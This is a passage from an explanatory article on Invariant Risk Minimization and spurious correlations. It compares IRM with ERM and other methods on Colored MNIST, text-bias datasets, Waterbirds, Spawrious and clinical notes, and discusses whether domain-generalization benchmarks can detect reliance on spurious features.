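IRM's lead on examples with a wrong clue falls from 100 points to 4.3, and then to 2.5 and 1.5 for the natural biases. The lead for word overlap is smaller than IRM's standard deviation of 3.9 points across random seeds.

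IRM's lead shrinks partly because ERM does better. A BERT model trained without markers scored about 89%, so the sentences predict the label better than a marker that is right 80% of the time. But IRM also removes less of the bias. When the marker went from 80% right to always wrong, ERM's accuracy fell by 14.3 points and IRM's by 8.8, which is 38% less. On Colored MNIST, IRM's drop was 94% smaller than ERM's in the nine-rate test described earlier.

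Dranker and colleagues also found that, with artificial markers, IRM beat ERM only when a large share of the examples carried an informative marker. Colored MNIST always meets this condition because every training example contains the spurious feature. In the study's natural datasets, about 82% of examples had a usable clue in the hypothesis and 52% had one in the word overlap. On smaller natural datasets, some IRM runs fell to near-chance accuracy, as they can on Colored MNIST.

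Any benefit was also specific to the bias that defined the environments. On HANS, a separate set of sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on word overlap, the IRM model did worse than ERM. On another challenge set, designed to test for hypothesis bias, IRM and ERM did equally well.

### Whether other benchmarks can detect the benefit

These results support the view that IRM's performance on Colored MNIST overstates how well it works on other data. The DomainBed results are weaker evidence for this, because a benchmark can show the benefit of ignoring a spurious feature only if using that feature lowers test accuracy.

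Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a criterion in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on unfamiliar data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. The paper derives conditions under which a change in the data reveals reliance on spurious features, and shows that strong accuracy on the line should not appear when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop abstract, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gives one such condition: the spurious link must reverse or become much less informative in the test data.

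Colored MNIST meets this condition by construction. Relying more on color raises a model's training accuracy but lowers its accuracy in the test environment, where the correlation between color and label is reversed, so the models that do best on the training data tend to do worst on the test data.

Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the standard datasets they examined, so they call those datasets misspecified for this purpose. DomainBed's results are consistent with this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that larger networks, altered training images and careful tuning, all standard ways to improve accuracy on familiar data, also worked very well on unfamiliar data.

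Harmful spurious features also occur outside toy tasks. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study in which a model learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. The condition leads to the tube, much as the label determines the color in Colored MNIST. A model that relied on tubes could miss patients who had not yet been treated.

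An average can also hide such failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that "accuracy on the line" can result from pooling dissimilar test examples, and that coherent subsets of common benchmarks do not follow this pattern. A photographic dataset may therefore contain a harmful shortcut even if its overall score suggests otherwise.

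Colored MNIST is a useful test only with the right settings. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added another training environment. When color agreed with the label 70% of the time in that environment, the baseline methods still did far worse in the reversed environment than elsewhere. Most of that gap closed when color usually disagreed with the label in the added environment, a setting the paper calls "−80%". If that name means 20% agreement, color predicts the label correctly for only about 63% of the pooled training images. Shape is correct more often, so ordinary training would tend to favor it.

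Label noise can also determine whether a benchmark built from the same digits and colors rewards ignoring color. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested a variant of Colored MNIST with a weaker link between color and label and with clean test labels. When the training labels had little noise, models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on the new data. With more noise, the relationship reversed.

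### What recent tests add

Experiments from 2026 include tasks in which the spurious correlation changes at test time. ERM often fails on these tasks, as critics of the standard benchmarks would expect, but IRM does not reliably fix the problem.

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, compared several methods on Colored MNIST and two other kinds of data. Waterbirds places pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. Spawrious consists of AI-generated pictures of dogs, whose breeds go with certain backgrounds in training and different ones at test. These are average accuracies in percent over three runs:

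| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | Spawrious, easy | Spawrious, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 33.0 | 62.9 | 91.0 | 77.4 |
| IRM | 65.1 | 89.2 | 93.0 | 64.7 |
| MMD | 65.4 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 76.6 |
| DANN | 67.3 | 90.7 | 94.0 | 76.8 |
| Group DRO | 66.1 | 90.5 | 95.1 | 77.7 |

ERM has the lowest score on Colored MNIST but the second-highest on hard Spawrious, where it beats IRM by 12.7 points. In the hard version, each breed appears with two backgrounds in training. If a breed keeps the same two backgrounds in every training environment, they reliably predict the breed in all of them, so an invariance penalty doesn't discourage the model from using them. That would explain why IRM doesn't help, but not why it does so much worse than ERM.

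IRM's gain over ERM on Waterbirds isn't specific to the IRM penalty, because MMD, DANN and Group DRO all improve on ERM by at least as much. The gain may come partly from sampling, since ERM used randomly sampled training images while the other methods used samples balanced across environments or groups.

Results on text are even less encouraging. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested ERM and IRM on clinical notes and online posts from two sources. In the training data, the outcome to be predicted, such as drug abuse, was about four times as common in one source as in the other. In the test data, this relationship was reversed. Over three datasets, accuracy on each method's worst combination of source and label averaged 57% for ERM and 59% for IRM.

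For ERM, worst-group accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the reversal, though this comparison covers only five training runs per dataset. The reversal is still the kind of change that Salaudeen and colleagues ask for. IRM's small gain is therefore hard to attribute to a benchmark that can't detect the use of spurious features.

The task may still be a poor match for IRM. When the sources and labels are equally common, a four-to-one ratio means the outcome occurs in about 80% of texts from one source and 20% from the other. The same ambiguous phrase should then indicate a different probability of drug abuse in each source, so IRM can treat even a genuine sign of drug abuse as unstable. Tan and colleagues instead derive the goal that predictions should not depend on the source once the label is known. But C-DANN, a method built to match features in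 this way, averaged only 56%.

The best result, 65%, came from discarding training examples until the source no longer predicted the label. For Colored MNIST, this would mean discarding images until color matched the label half the time. Like removing the color, this works only if someone already knows which feature is spurious.

Lopez-Paz attributes IRM's limited success partly to the method itself. Each label provides only a few bits of information, which leaves many possible explanations of the data, and the optimization problem is hard. Lopez-Paz suggests looking for invariance in the longer answers of language models, by asking the same question in different contexts and keeping what the answers have in common. This proposal is a sketch, and Lopez-Paz reports no experiments.
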